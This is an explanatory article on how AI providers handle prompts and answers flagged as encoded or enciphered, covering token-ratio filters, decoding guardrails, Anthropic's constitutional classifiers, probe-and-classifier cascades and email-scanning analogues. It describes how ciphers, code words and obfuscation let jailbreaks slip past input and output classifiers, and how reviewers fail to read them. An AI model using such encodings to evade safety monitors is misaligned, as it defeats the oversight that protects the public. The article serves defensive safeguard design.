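# Responding to Text Flagged as Encoded When Its Content Is Unknown

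## What an obfuscation flag says and what it leaves unknown

Companies that offer large language models to the public check users' inputs and the models' outputs. Many of these checks look for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Others look only at form and raise an obfuscation flag when text appears to be encoded, enciphered or otherwise disguised, often without decoding any of it. The company must then decide how to respond to text that nobody on its side has read. It can refuse the request, pass it to a stronger reviewer, let a weaker model answer, ask the user for plain text, or let the exchange go ahead and watch the account. Which response makes sense depends heavily on how often flagged text is harmful in real traffic and whether attackers just switch to disguises that raise no flag.

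Suppose a user pastes an 84-character block beginning `VGhpcyBpcyBhIHNpbXBs` and asks the model to decode it and do what it says. The guarded model (the one whose inputs and outputs the safeguards check) can probably read the block, but the filter in front of it cannot. The filter flags the block because a measurement of the text falls outside the range for ordinary English. The flag would look the same whether the block held a request for help with a nerve agent or a line from a programming exercise.

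### Three states of knowledge

Suspicious text can be decoded and harmful, decoded and harmless, or flagged but undecoded. Once text is decoded, the same rules apply to it as to any other plain text. The five responses matter for text that is flagged but undecoded.

Software can decode some encoded text automatically. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for company chatbots that first tries to decode a prompt as base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 printable characters. It then checks whether the prompt is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. If neither step works, it tries every shift of the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and keeps the version that a language detector classes as English. A classifier, a model trained to score text for harm, then processes the result. The full system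 blocked 94% of 18,790 attack prompts made with ten techniques, several of which did not involve encoding. In a separate test of the system's parts, the deciphering step added 18.6 percentage points. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a similar design, which finds runs of base64 by pattern, decodes them and labels the result "DECODED" before scoring it.

Systems like these decode only the encodings on their list. Text in any other cipher stays unreadable, so a harm score for it is of little use. According to *Reflex-Guard*, undecoded base64 prompts look much like benign prompts in the numerical representation its classifier uses, so a low score is no evidence that the contents are harmless.

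A probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations instead of its text, does not solve this problem if the model cannot read the cipher either. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for harmful intent on five character-level ciphers that the underlying model, Llama 3.1, could not interpret. The probes ranked a harmful text above a harmless one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can hardly carry out a request it cannot read, so the risk comes mainly from text that the model can read but the safeguards cannot.

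These states describe what the operator knows, so the same block can move from one to another. The block in the example is ordinary base64, and one line of code decodes it to "This is a simple test sentence to see how tokenization works." An operator who runs quick decoders first will have fewer undecoded flags to deal with. The blocks that remain will include ciphers whose key the parties agreed on elsewhere, and strings such as random identifiers, which contain no message to decode.

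### How a filter flags text without decoding it

The characters-per-token filter is the simplest form of the mechanism. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, October 2025) presents the filter, which needs only a count that every language model service already makes.

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start from single bytes, merge the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new entry, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. Common words become single tokens. A string that hardly ever occurred in that body of text has no entry of its own, so the tokenizer builds it from fragments of a few characters each. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters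 per token for ordinary English.

The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags anything under a threshold, which is 2.92 for the tokenizer behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test sentence above has 61 characters, and *Empirically estimating tokens per word across languages* (2025) shows that this tokenizer splits it into 13 tokens, or 4.7 characters per token. Base64 writes every three bytes as four characters and pads the last group, so the 61 characters become 84. The filter flags the encoded sentence if it takes 29 or more tokens, since the ratio is then at most 84 / 29 = 2.90. At 28 tokens the ratio is 3 and the sentence passes. To pass, the encoded string would therefore have to split into tokens averaging at least three characters, although it contains hardly any sequences that are common in ordinary writing.

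The effect is easier to see with a cipher that doesn't change the length of the text. Zychlinski and Kainan took 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which GPT-4o's tokenizer turns into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three places, the passage takes 294 tokens and the ratio drops to 2.1. Changing only some of the characters also lowers the ratio. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, randomly replaced more and more of an essay's characters and found that the ratio decays exponentially, so it falls fastest with the first changes.

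To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven open datasets and disguised each in five ways: base64, binary, a Caesar shift, reversed text, and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. They then chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, base64 against plain | Accuracy, reversed against plain | Accuracy, all five against plain |
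|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The accuracy figures for the Caesar cipher, leetspeak and binary match those for base64 for every tokenizer. Most likely, the filter made the same mistakes each time, misclassifying plain prompts that fell below the threshold. If so, GPT-4o's 0.4% error is roughly 160 prompts, or 0.8% of the plain ones. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3.

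The method works on text as short as about three tokens, so it can also handle a mostly plain prompt with one disguised stretch, where an average over the whole text would hide the anomaly. For those cases, Zychlinski and Kainan slide a window, five tokens wide in their example, along the prompt and compute the ratio inside it.

These are very good results for telling five known disguises from ordinary English prompts. But about six in ten of the plain prompts come from two collections, one about the video game Dota 2 and one about a science exhibit. The paper reports no separate results for plain prompts full of serial numbers, keys or data files, which the filter is most likely to flag by mistake. The ratio measures how familiar a string is, so disguises that read as ordinary language, such as agreed code words, don't change it.

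### Innocent text that looks the same

Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text, including essays, Python code, web pages, financial tables, digits of pi, emoji and UUIDs (long random labels that software gives to records). For most models, the number of characters per token varied almost tenfold, from emoji at the bottom to essays and code at the top. Ordinary source code should therefore pass a characters-per-token filter easily. Minified code is more likely to cause a false alarm, because a build tool has removed the spaces and shortened names to a letter or two, which eliminates most of the long familiar strings.

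Access tokens, the random keys with which one program logs in to another, fall far below the threshold. *Rare Not Random*, a post by the maintainer of a tool that searches source code for leaked credentials, describes using the same ratio of characters to tokens to find them. A 24-character example key takes 22 tokens, a ratio of 1.1. With a cutoff of 2.5, the method caught 98.6% of the real secrets in a labeled collection of strings from code repositories. It did poorly on passwords like "password123", which are close to natural language. A developer who pastes in a configuration file containing a key and asks why the program will not start could easily set off a sliding-window filter meant for disguised prompts.

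Hashes, the fixed-length fingerprints that software computes from files, also look random. So do many file contents, such as the images that e-mail programs and web pages routinely carry as base64, which is encoded text. Biologists paste in genetic sequences, which are long runs of four letters with few words in them. Puzzle solvers and students in security courses paste in real ciphers as exercises in reading the hidden message.

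Amazon Web Services (AWS) cites false alarms of this kind and the computing required as reasons for not trying to decode everything its customers' users send. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists product codes, technical documentation and code examples as possible false alarms. It also offers customers with stricter needs a rule that blocks encoded text outright. The rule concerns only the text's form, so the four sample strings that define it are harmless. Three decode to "Hello world" and one to "This is a secret message".

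The filter can also flag unencoded text because of the language it is written in. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured characters per token on ordinary Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. With Qwen 3's tokenizer, English gets 5.1, Turkish 2.9, Arabic and Russian 2.6, Thai 1.8, Chinese 1.7, Japanese and Korean 1.4, and Hindi 1.1, which is about the same as the access key. The filter's threshold for that tokenizer is 2.69, so it would flag ordinary articles in seven of the 15 languages.

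Zychlinski and Kainan noticed the problem with Chinese and Arabic and propose a second check with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older and largely English model. The tokenizer breaks a Chinese character into several fragments, and each fragment, converted back to text on its own, yields at least one character, so the pieces are together longer than the original. This does not happen with English or base64, and in their data the check separates Chinese and Arabic from encoded English. They did not report results for Russian, Hindi, Thai or Korean, and they did not study enciphered text in non-Latin scripts. An operator with users around the world would have to test these cases before trusting the filter.

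An obfuscation flag can be wrong because the text is not encoded at all or because it is encoded for an ordinary technical reason. How much weight a single flag deserves depends on how common such text is compared with disguised harmful requests.

### Flags on the prompt and flags on the answer

A filter can run on the user's input, the model's output, or both. When the input is encoded but the answer is in plain language, an ordinary content check can still read the answer. AWS relies on this by default, so its safeguards let encoded input through to the model and check the response. This doesn't work when the output is also encoded, which is why AWS has a separate filter for prompts that ask the model to encode its reply. Such prompts are often readable, and then the operator knows more than it would from a flag alone, because it can see that the user asked for an encoded answer.

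*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar division of labor between separate input and output classifiers, built to keep a model from giving out information on weapons of mass destruction. Encoded text was only one of the problems they addressed, so the results should be applied to obfuscation flags with some caution. Anthropic trained the input classifier, among other things, to block attempts to set up coded communication or to disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. Such answers are easier to assess with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This also helps innocent users, because a column of hexadecimal that looks odd alone is ordinary after a request to convert a list of colors.

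An operator who gets a flag on the prompt can hold back the whole answer while deciding what to do. But answers usually stream to the user as the model produces them, so by the time an answer is flagged, the user has already received some of it and the operator cannot take it back. Sharma and colleagues designed their output classifier for streaming. At each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream once the estimate crosses a threshold. During their tests, a deployment error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, or about 500 characters of English at four characters per token.

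Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a current guide for developers, describes what happens when an answer is blocked partway through. The application receives the partial text and a marker that the stream ended in a refusal. The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the conversation, because continuing with the same history leads to more refusals. Anthropic also charges for the input and for the tokens sent before the block. If text is flagged midstream, then, asking for plain text or calling in a reviewer interrupts an answer the user has begun to read.

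### The five responses

- Refusal: the operator blocks the exchange and returns no answer, or no more of an answer that has already begun.
- Escalation: the operator sends the flagged exchange to a stronger automated or human reviewer before deciding what to do with it.
- Fallback: the operator blocks the request on the stronger model and has a less capable model answer it.
- Asking for plain text: the operator holds the request and invites the user to send it again without the encoding.
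- Letting it through and watching the account: the guarded model answers as usual, while the operator records the flag and looks for a pattern in what the account does over time.

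## The case for refusing text that cannot be read

Refusal is the simplest of the five responses. The argument for it is that a content filter clears a message by reading it and finding nothing harmful, so it can't clear a message it can't read. If an operator lets the text through anyway, anyone can avoid every content filter by encoding a request and asking for an encoded answer.

This gap is serious because a cipher works the same way whatever the text is about. Sharma and colleagues built Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get past safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. They argue that a beginner trying to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't check whether those answers are right, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use.

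They illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. Someone with an unguarded AI model has a 95% chance of completing each step. They assume that with the safeguards in place, an attacker as good as their best tester gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time. Otherwise the attacker gets half the detail and has a 50% chance of completing the step. The average is 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95^50, or about 8%, to 0.77^50, or about two in a million. Real steps aren't independent and people recover from mistakes, so the numbers are only illustrative. But if the operator tolerated a cipher that the guarded model understands, the cipher would work at all 50 steps, and the attacker's chance of finishing would return to about 8%.

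Refusing a harmless request usually does much less harm than answering a harmful one. Most people who paste in encoded text have the original or can produce it, and they can send the request again in plain words within a minute or so. Let p be the precision of the flag (the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful), H the harm done by answering a harmful one, and C the harm done by refusing a harmless one. If refusing prevents the harm, it is the better policy when p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H). If H is 10,000 times as large as C, refusal is worthwhile as soon as about one flagged exchange in 10,000 is harmful. Most objections to refusal are about C, which can be far more than a lost minute.

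### Anthropic's rule against coded communication

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in January 2025, are the clearest example of a provider blocking coded text because of its form. The rule exists because the output classifier receives only the answer. If a user first tells the model to call every dangerous ingredient by the name of a kitchen one, the answer looks like a recipe, and nobody could tell otherwise without the prompt. Only the input classifier can detect the code being set up, so it has to protect the output classifier by blocking the attempt.

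Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what to block and what to allow. The published version, which covers chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows subjects such as the chemistry of baking or wastewater treatment. It also classes phishing, insider trading and other wrongdoing outside chemistry as harmless, so that the classifiers learn not to block them.

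A version of Claude without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category on the list. Anthropic expanded and varied this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It then trained two language models as classifiers on this larger set and a pool of ordinary harmless conversations. The input classifier gives one verdict on the whole input, while the output classifier can stop an answer partway through. To check whether it does so early enough, Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. It blocked 96.7% of them, and in 117 cases the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

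Under the instructions sent with each conversation, the input classifier must flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or another form of encryption, "regardless of the actual content of the cipher or encryption". It must also flag a completely unintelligible conversation, "so we can investigate further". Everything else in the instructions concerns chemical weapons, but the cipher rule also covers a child who teaches the model a letter-shifting game. The rule has to be this broad because the classifier doesn't know what people will say in the code, so it can't restrict the rule to chemistry.

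This still falls short of refusing everything that a simple obfuscation filter flags. Anthropic's classifiers are language models that can read common encodings such as base64, and the instructions don't mention a user who pastes in one encoded block and asks what it is. The classifiers may miss things that the guarded model understands. To reduce computation, Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Sonnet may be able to read ciphers that Haiku can't. The rule about unintelligible text is a fallback for those cases.

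### How well the system worked

Sharma and colleagues tested the system with jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons, using ciphers, translations and rewordings among other attacks. The researchers held out 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The guarded system refused more than 95% of these, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 14%. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Sharma and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

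These figures describe the whole system. Sharma and colleagues did not measure the rule on coded communication separately, so its share of the blocked attacks and of the extra refusals is unknown. The small rise in refusals still suggests that the rule rarely blocks ordinary chat by mistake, since any such conversations would be among those 19 or so.

An earlier prototype gives some idea of how much the input classifier contributes. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to attack the prototype, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers later reran a sample of the participants' prompts. About 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% after the input classifier was added, and 0.5% after the output classifier was added too. Checking the input clearly helped a lot, though most of what the input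 classifier blocks has nothing to do with codes. The prototype was also far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

The system did less well in February 2025, when Anthropic opened a version of it to the public for a week. One team found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful strategies included ciphers and encodings that got around the output classifier, which confirms that encoded answers are a real weakness of an output check. But the rule against coded communication did not stop all of these attempts, and a policy of refusal can only refuse what the classifier recognizes. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that Anthropic has since replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier.

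### What email systems do with attachments they can't scan

Email administrators have faced a similar problem for much longer. A scanner can detect that an attachment has a password but can't open it to look for a virus. Google's *Admins can take action on password protected office files* (2016) announced a filter that let administrators reject or reroute messages with such attachments. Google built it partly for companies that must keep unencrypted copies of their mail.

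Google's *Filter messages with attachments* describes rules that let Gmail administrators reject a message, quarantine it for review or change how it is delivered, for instance by removing the attachment. A separate setting in Google's *Advanced phishing and malware protection* applies to encrypted attachments from senders who have a poor reputation or no history with Gmail. By default, it delivers the message with a warning. Google's *File types blocked in Gmail* lists "password-protected archives with archived content" among the attachments that Gmail doesn't allow, which seems to mean archives inside a locked archive. Gmail can read the names of the files in a locked archive, but it can't scan a second archive inside, so it can check even less of these attachments than of other encrypted ones.

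Microsoft also leaves the decision mostly to the customer. Microsoft's *Inspect message attachments* explains how an administrator can write a rule that blocks any message with an attachment that has a password or that the system can't inspect. In July 2026, Microsoft's *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* announced a more specific option for its Defender security service, which quarantines messages whose locked attachments Defender can't scan. The option is off unless an administrator turns it on. The recipient can release an eligible message by entering the attachment's password, and Defender then opens the file in an isolated environment and checks it before delivery. Administrators can release messages without the password and can exempt some file types.

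OPSWAT's *Password protected attachments*, the documentation for a commercial email gateway, explains that the gateway blocks encrypted files by default because encryption hides their real and possibly malicious contents. Indiana University's *If the IU Mail Delivery System modified an email message you received* explains that the university instead adds a warning and delivers the message, because many legitimate senders encrypt their attachments.

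| Mail system | Attachment | Default | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (Google) | Encrypted, from an untrusted sender | Deliver with a warning | Spam folder or quarantine |
| Gmail (Google) | Locked archive with archived content | Block | Share the file through Google Drive |
| Defender for Office 365 (Microsoft) | Locked, and the scan could not be completed | No quarantine on this ground | Quarantine, with release by password or by an administrator |
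| Exchange Online (Microsoft) | Locked or impossible to inspect | No rule until an administrator writes one | Block the message, among other actions |
| Email Gateway Security (OPSWAT) | Encrypted | Block | Quarantine, then rescan with the password |

Google and Microsoft both offer refusal, but neither makes it the general default for files they can't scan. This counts against the idea that no responsible operator would let unreadable content through. But email is only loosely comparable to a language model. Its lenient defaults depend partly on a cautious recipient. The recipient is the person the scanner protects, so they have good reason to take a warning seriously, and their own computer may check the file again when it opens. With a language model, the person who would see the warning is the one who sent the encoded request. If that person is an attacker, the warning does nothing, and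 the guarded model decodes the text and acts on it right away.

### Users who cannot resend

The argument for refusal depends on an honest user being able to resend the text in plain words, but hashes, access keys and genetic sequences have no readable original. A student who asks for help breaking a cipher can't restate the message because they don't know what it says. Someone who teaches the model an invented language for a novel could supply a translation, but then the model would no longer be practicing the language.

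Refusing flagged text does more harm when the detector is crude. Zychlinski and Kainan propose their characters-per-token filter as a guardrail that stops prompts before they reach the model, which amounts to refusing on the flag alone. With one of the thresholds they chose, the filter would also stop ordinary articles in Hindi, Thai and several other languages. Asking a Hindi speaker to resend the message in plain text wouldn't help, because it is already plain text. These users would lose access to the service unless they wrote in another language, so an operator has to fix these errors before refusal is defensible.

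Refusals cause a different problem for automated systems. Many requests to a language model come from other programs, such as one that sorts a company's incoming mail overnight. If a customer's message contains an encoded image or a long key and the model refuses it, nobody is there to rephrase the request, and the customer may not know that a model is involved. At best, the program skips the message and a member of staff finds it the next day; at worst, it stops and holds up every message behind it. Sharma and colleagues measured their 0.38-point rise in refusals on Claude.ai, where people type to a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about automated traffic, which probably contains more machine-generated text.

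Even a user who could easily resend the text in readable form may not know to do it. If the refusal doesn't mention the encoding, a person who asked for help with a harmless configuration file may conclude that the subject is forbidden. Google's mail rules let an administrator write an explanation that goes to the sender of a rejected message, and an AI provider could do the same. The claim that refusal delays an honest user by only a minute depends on such an explanation.

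A provider that refuses text because it is encoded should say so, since keeping the reason secret mostly hurts honest users. Feedback helps attackers, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that telling participants in their testing program which submitted answers had passed gave them more information than a real attacker would normally get. But telling users that the system won't accept encoded text reveals very little, because an attacker could learn the same thing by submitting a harmless encoded sentence.

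### Refusing only where the stakes are highest

A supporter of refusal can accept all of this and reply that the policy doesn't have to apply everywhere. The operator could refuse unreadable text only in domains where a single answer might contribute to mass harm, or only on the most capable models.

Limiting refusal to certain domains is hard because the operator usually can't tell what an undecoded message is about. That is why Anthropic's rule covers every cipher, even though its classifiers look only for chemical weapons. The limit can work when part of the conversation is readable. For example, the operator has good reason to refuse a prompt that discusses toxins in plain English and then switches to an unknown cipher, but not one with a random string in the middle of a program. The limit can also work for a whole product, such as a chemistry assistant, where the operator knows the subject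 in advance.

People who work in a dangerous domain for honest reasons would then suffer most from wrongful refusals. The system that barely changed the refusal rate on general traffic wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier test. On real users' chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself had refused. These errors concern chemistry in plain English, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate on encoded text, but they show that an average over all users can hide a much higher error rate for a few of them. When Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers that caught the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes arose partly because the classifiers didn't understand the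 material well enough.

Limiting refusal to the most capable models is more practical, since the operator always knows which model is about to answer. Sharma and colleagues had this use in mind for the classifiers, which they hoped would make it safe to release models past a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. At that threshold, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Models below it can't give as much dangerous help in response to an encoded request, so H is smaller and the case for refusing weakens quickly. If a harmful answer from a weaker model is only ten times as bad as a mistaken refusal, refusing is worthwhile only when more than one in 11 flagged exchanges is harmful, compared with about one in 10,000 in the earlier example.

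## The case for sending flagged text to a stronger reviewer

Refusing flagged text hurts honest users mainly when the detector is wrong. If the operator sends the text to a stronger reviewer instead, a mistake usually just uses some computing and adds a short delay, and the user never hears about it. The first detector can then be cheap to run and far too sensitive, because a better reviewer checks its flags before anyone is refused. That reviewer can be slow and expensive to run because it handles only a small part of the traffic. Engineers call this sequence of checks a cascade.

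Suppose a filter flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. An operator who refused everything it flagged would refuse one harmless request in 20. Adding a reviewer that clears 99% of the false alarms would reduce that to one in 2,000. If the reviewer also catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, the filter and reviewer together catch 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, of all harmful requests. Wrongful refusals fall a hundredfold for a small loss of protection, but only if the reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is difficult when the text is encoded.

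### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of such a cascade, the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system. The cascade still screens for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the published rates don't separate encoded text from plain text. They show what escalation can do in general, but the rates for text flagged as obfuscated could be quite different.

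Some attackers got past the 2025 system's answer classifier with code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so Anthropic replaced its two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone first, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the guarded model writes. In Anthropic's tests, attackers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt.

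Used alone, the exchange classifier takes about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. The old system checked prompts with a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and answers with a smaller model. An exchange classifier has to understand both, so Anthropic ran the Haiku-sized model on every answer too.

To reduce cost, the researchers first ran every exchange through a smaller classifier that cost about a third as much as the main one. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant passing about 10% of traffic to the main classifier. If the small classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the main one costs 3, checking 100 exchanges costs 100 units for the first stage and 30 for the second, compared with 300 for running the main classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of the new total, so most of any further saving had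 to come from that stage.

The final version therefore starts with a probe, which multiplies the guarded model's activations by learned weights and adds up the result for each token. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. That would be a serious fault in a system that refused requests on the probe's score alone, but in a cascade it mostly leads to more reviews.

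When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so zero means even odds. If the probe gives +2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −3 (about 5%), the weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, slightly below even odds. With a refusal threshold at zero, the user would get an answer. The probe's score stays in the sum because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On attack attempts, their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did.

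This averaging could cause trouble with encoded text. If the classifier can't read a cipher and gives it a low score, that score counts as evidence that the text is harmless and can cancel a warning from the probe. Anthropic's classifier may avoid this because it was trained to block ciphers regardless of their content. An operator who copied the design with an ordinary harm classifier would have to check whether it gives ciphers low scores.

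Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, where the safeguards score real exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An operator who refused everything the probe escalated would refuse about 110 times as many exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the exchanges flagged for refusal were harmful.

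The table compares the four versions, taking the cost of the old pair of classifiers as 100.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 and compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the 2025 system, a drop of 87%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a small sample and Anthropic's later version of the same design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The exchange classifier alone refused slightly less than the final cascade. Since the systems guarded different models at different times, small gaps in these rates mean little. The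 cascade clearly achieves a similar refusal rate with a small fraction of the computing, but part of that saving came from a newer main classifier with more efficient software, which needed only a third as much computing as the old one, rather than from escalation.

### Cascades at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has tested a cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks, again without a separate test of encoded text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. The probe alone had a weighted error rate of 2.6% and Flash alone 2.0%, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as missed attacks. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent only about 8% of cases to Flash, the error rate fell below both, at about a fiftieth of the cost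 of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Sending still more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse.

In Google's design, the probe clears prompts with very low scores and blocks those with very high scores, and Flash handles only those in between. This wouldn't work for an obfuscation flag, because even the strongest signal that a text is encoded gives no information about whether it is harmful. Anthropic's version, in which every flag leads to a second check, suits encoded text better.

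OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes another cascade, in which small, fast classifiers select content in areas such as biology and self-harm and a reasoning model then reviews it against a detailed policy. This can still take a lot of compute. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total. For encoded text, an obfuscation flag can do the initial selection because it depends only on the text's form. A topic classifier can't, because it would have to read the text to identify its subject.

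### Reviewers that cannot read ciphers

In most of the tests so far, the reviewer could read the text it received, but a larger classifier doesn't help if it can't read the encoding either. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in plain text and in 19 disguises. On genuine ciphers, neither classifier blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts. The general-purpose models they were built on could decode only seven and five of the 19 disguises at all.

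The researchers also found little evidence that the classifiers react to encoding itself. An operator who escalated enciphered text to either one would therefore let nearly all of it through. The choice of reviewer matters even for simple disguises. When the disguise changed only the style of the letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none.

A classifier sometimes returns "safe" even though its activations contain the harmful content. Zhang and colleagues found this for about 8 of 100 harmful prompts on Llama Guard and 7 of 100 on WildGuard when the text had invisible characters between the letters. More training on what to block could fix these cases, but it can't help when the classifier never recovered the message.

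Both classifiers are small, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model would read more ciphers. The cascade makes such a model affordable. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of the service. If only 5.5% of traffic reaches that model, the added cost is closer to 5.5%. Anthropic's published system still uses a second-stage classifier built on a smaller model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 it guards.

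What a reviewer can do depends largely on how the guarded model learned the encoding. The model may have learned a standard encoding in its original training, the user may have explained a cipher in the conversation, or a customer may have trained the model on one beforehand.

### Finding the key in the conversation

A user who invents a cipher has to explain it to the model, so the key is normally in the conversation. A characters-per-token filter doesn't use the key, but a reviewer with the whole conversation can apply it and judge the decoded message like any other text. This would let through many of the harmless messages that a rule against ciphers blocks, such as those in a child's letter-shifting game.

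The exchange classifier is the closest thing to a test of this idea. According to Cunningham and colleagues, coded language, metaphors and word substitutions are easier to identify next to the prompt that set them up. They also found that attacks which scatter pieces of a request through a long text often became detectable once the model began to answer, but this was because the reassembled pieces often resembled ciphers the classifier was trained to block. In those cases the reviewer may be reacting to the form of the answer without working out what it contains, which still amounts to refusing encoded text. The researchers did not test how often the classifier can apply a key and clear a harmless message.

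The key may also be missing from what the reviewer receives. The user may have explained the cipher in an earlier conversation that the model can recall, or the operator may have shortened a long conversation to save money. An operator who wants the reviewer to find keys has to send it everything the guarded model had access to.

### Trying standard decodings

When the model already knows the encoding, as with base64, no key appears in the conversation. A reviewer can still try the common decodings in turn, as DecipherGuard does before it passes text to Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues report that DecipherGuard blocked 98.7% of harmful prompts in base64, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard alone. The share blocked rose from 4.8% to 84.9% for prompts in a Caesar cipher and from 32.7% to 76.3% for those in Zulu.

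Decoding explains only part of the system's success, because Yang and colleagues also gave Llama Guard extra training on examples of the attacks. With that training and no decoding, Llama Guard blocked 92.3% of all attack prompts, compared with 94.1% for the full system. Only three of the ten attack techniques used encoding or translation. Even if Llama Guard blocked every prompt from the other seven, it must have blocked at least 74% of the encoded and translated ones without decoding them. It may have learned to read some of them, but more likely it learned that text of this kind is usually an attack, since the extra training contained no harmless prompts.

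If so, part of DecipherGuard's success comes from blocking text because of its form. The false-alarm test would not reveal this, because it used 2,000 harmless prompts in plain English. The system blocked 1.1% of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless encoded text could trigger the deciphering step and that they did not measure how often. An operator who wants the second check to avoid blocking honest users should decode the text first and then use a classifier whose training included harmless encoded text.

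A fixed list of decoders is fast and easy to test, so it makes sense to run it first. A language model that can write and run code could decode more text, by guessing the type of cipher and checking whether the result is readable. It would take longer, but it would only need to run on flagged text that the list had failed to decode.

### Reading the guarded model's activations

A probe has an advantage over any outside reviewer because it reads the guarded model's activations. If the model can decode the text well enough to act on it, those activations should reflect the text's meaning, whatever the cipher.

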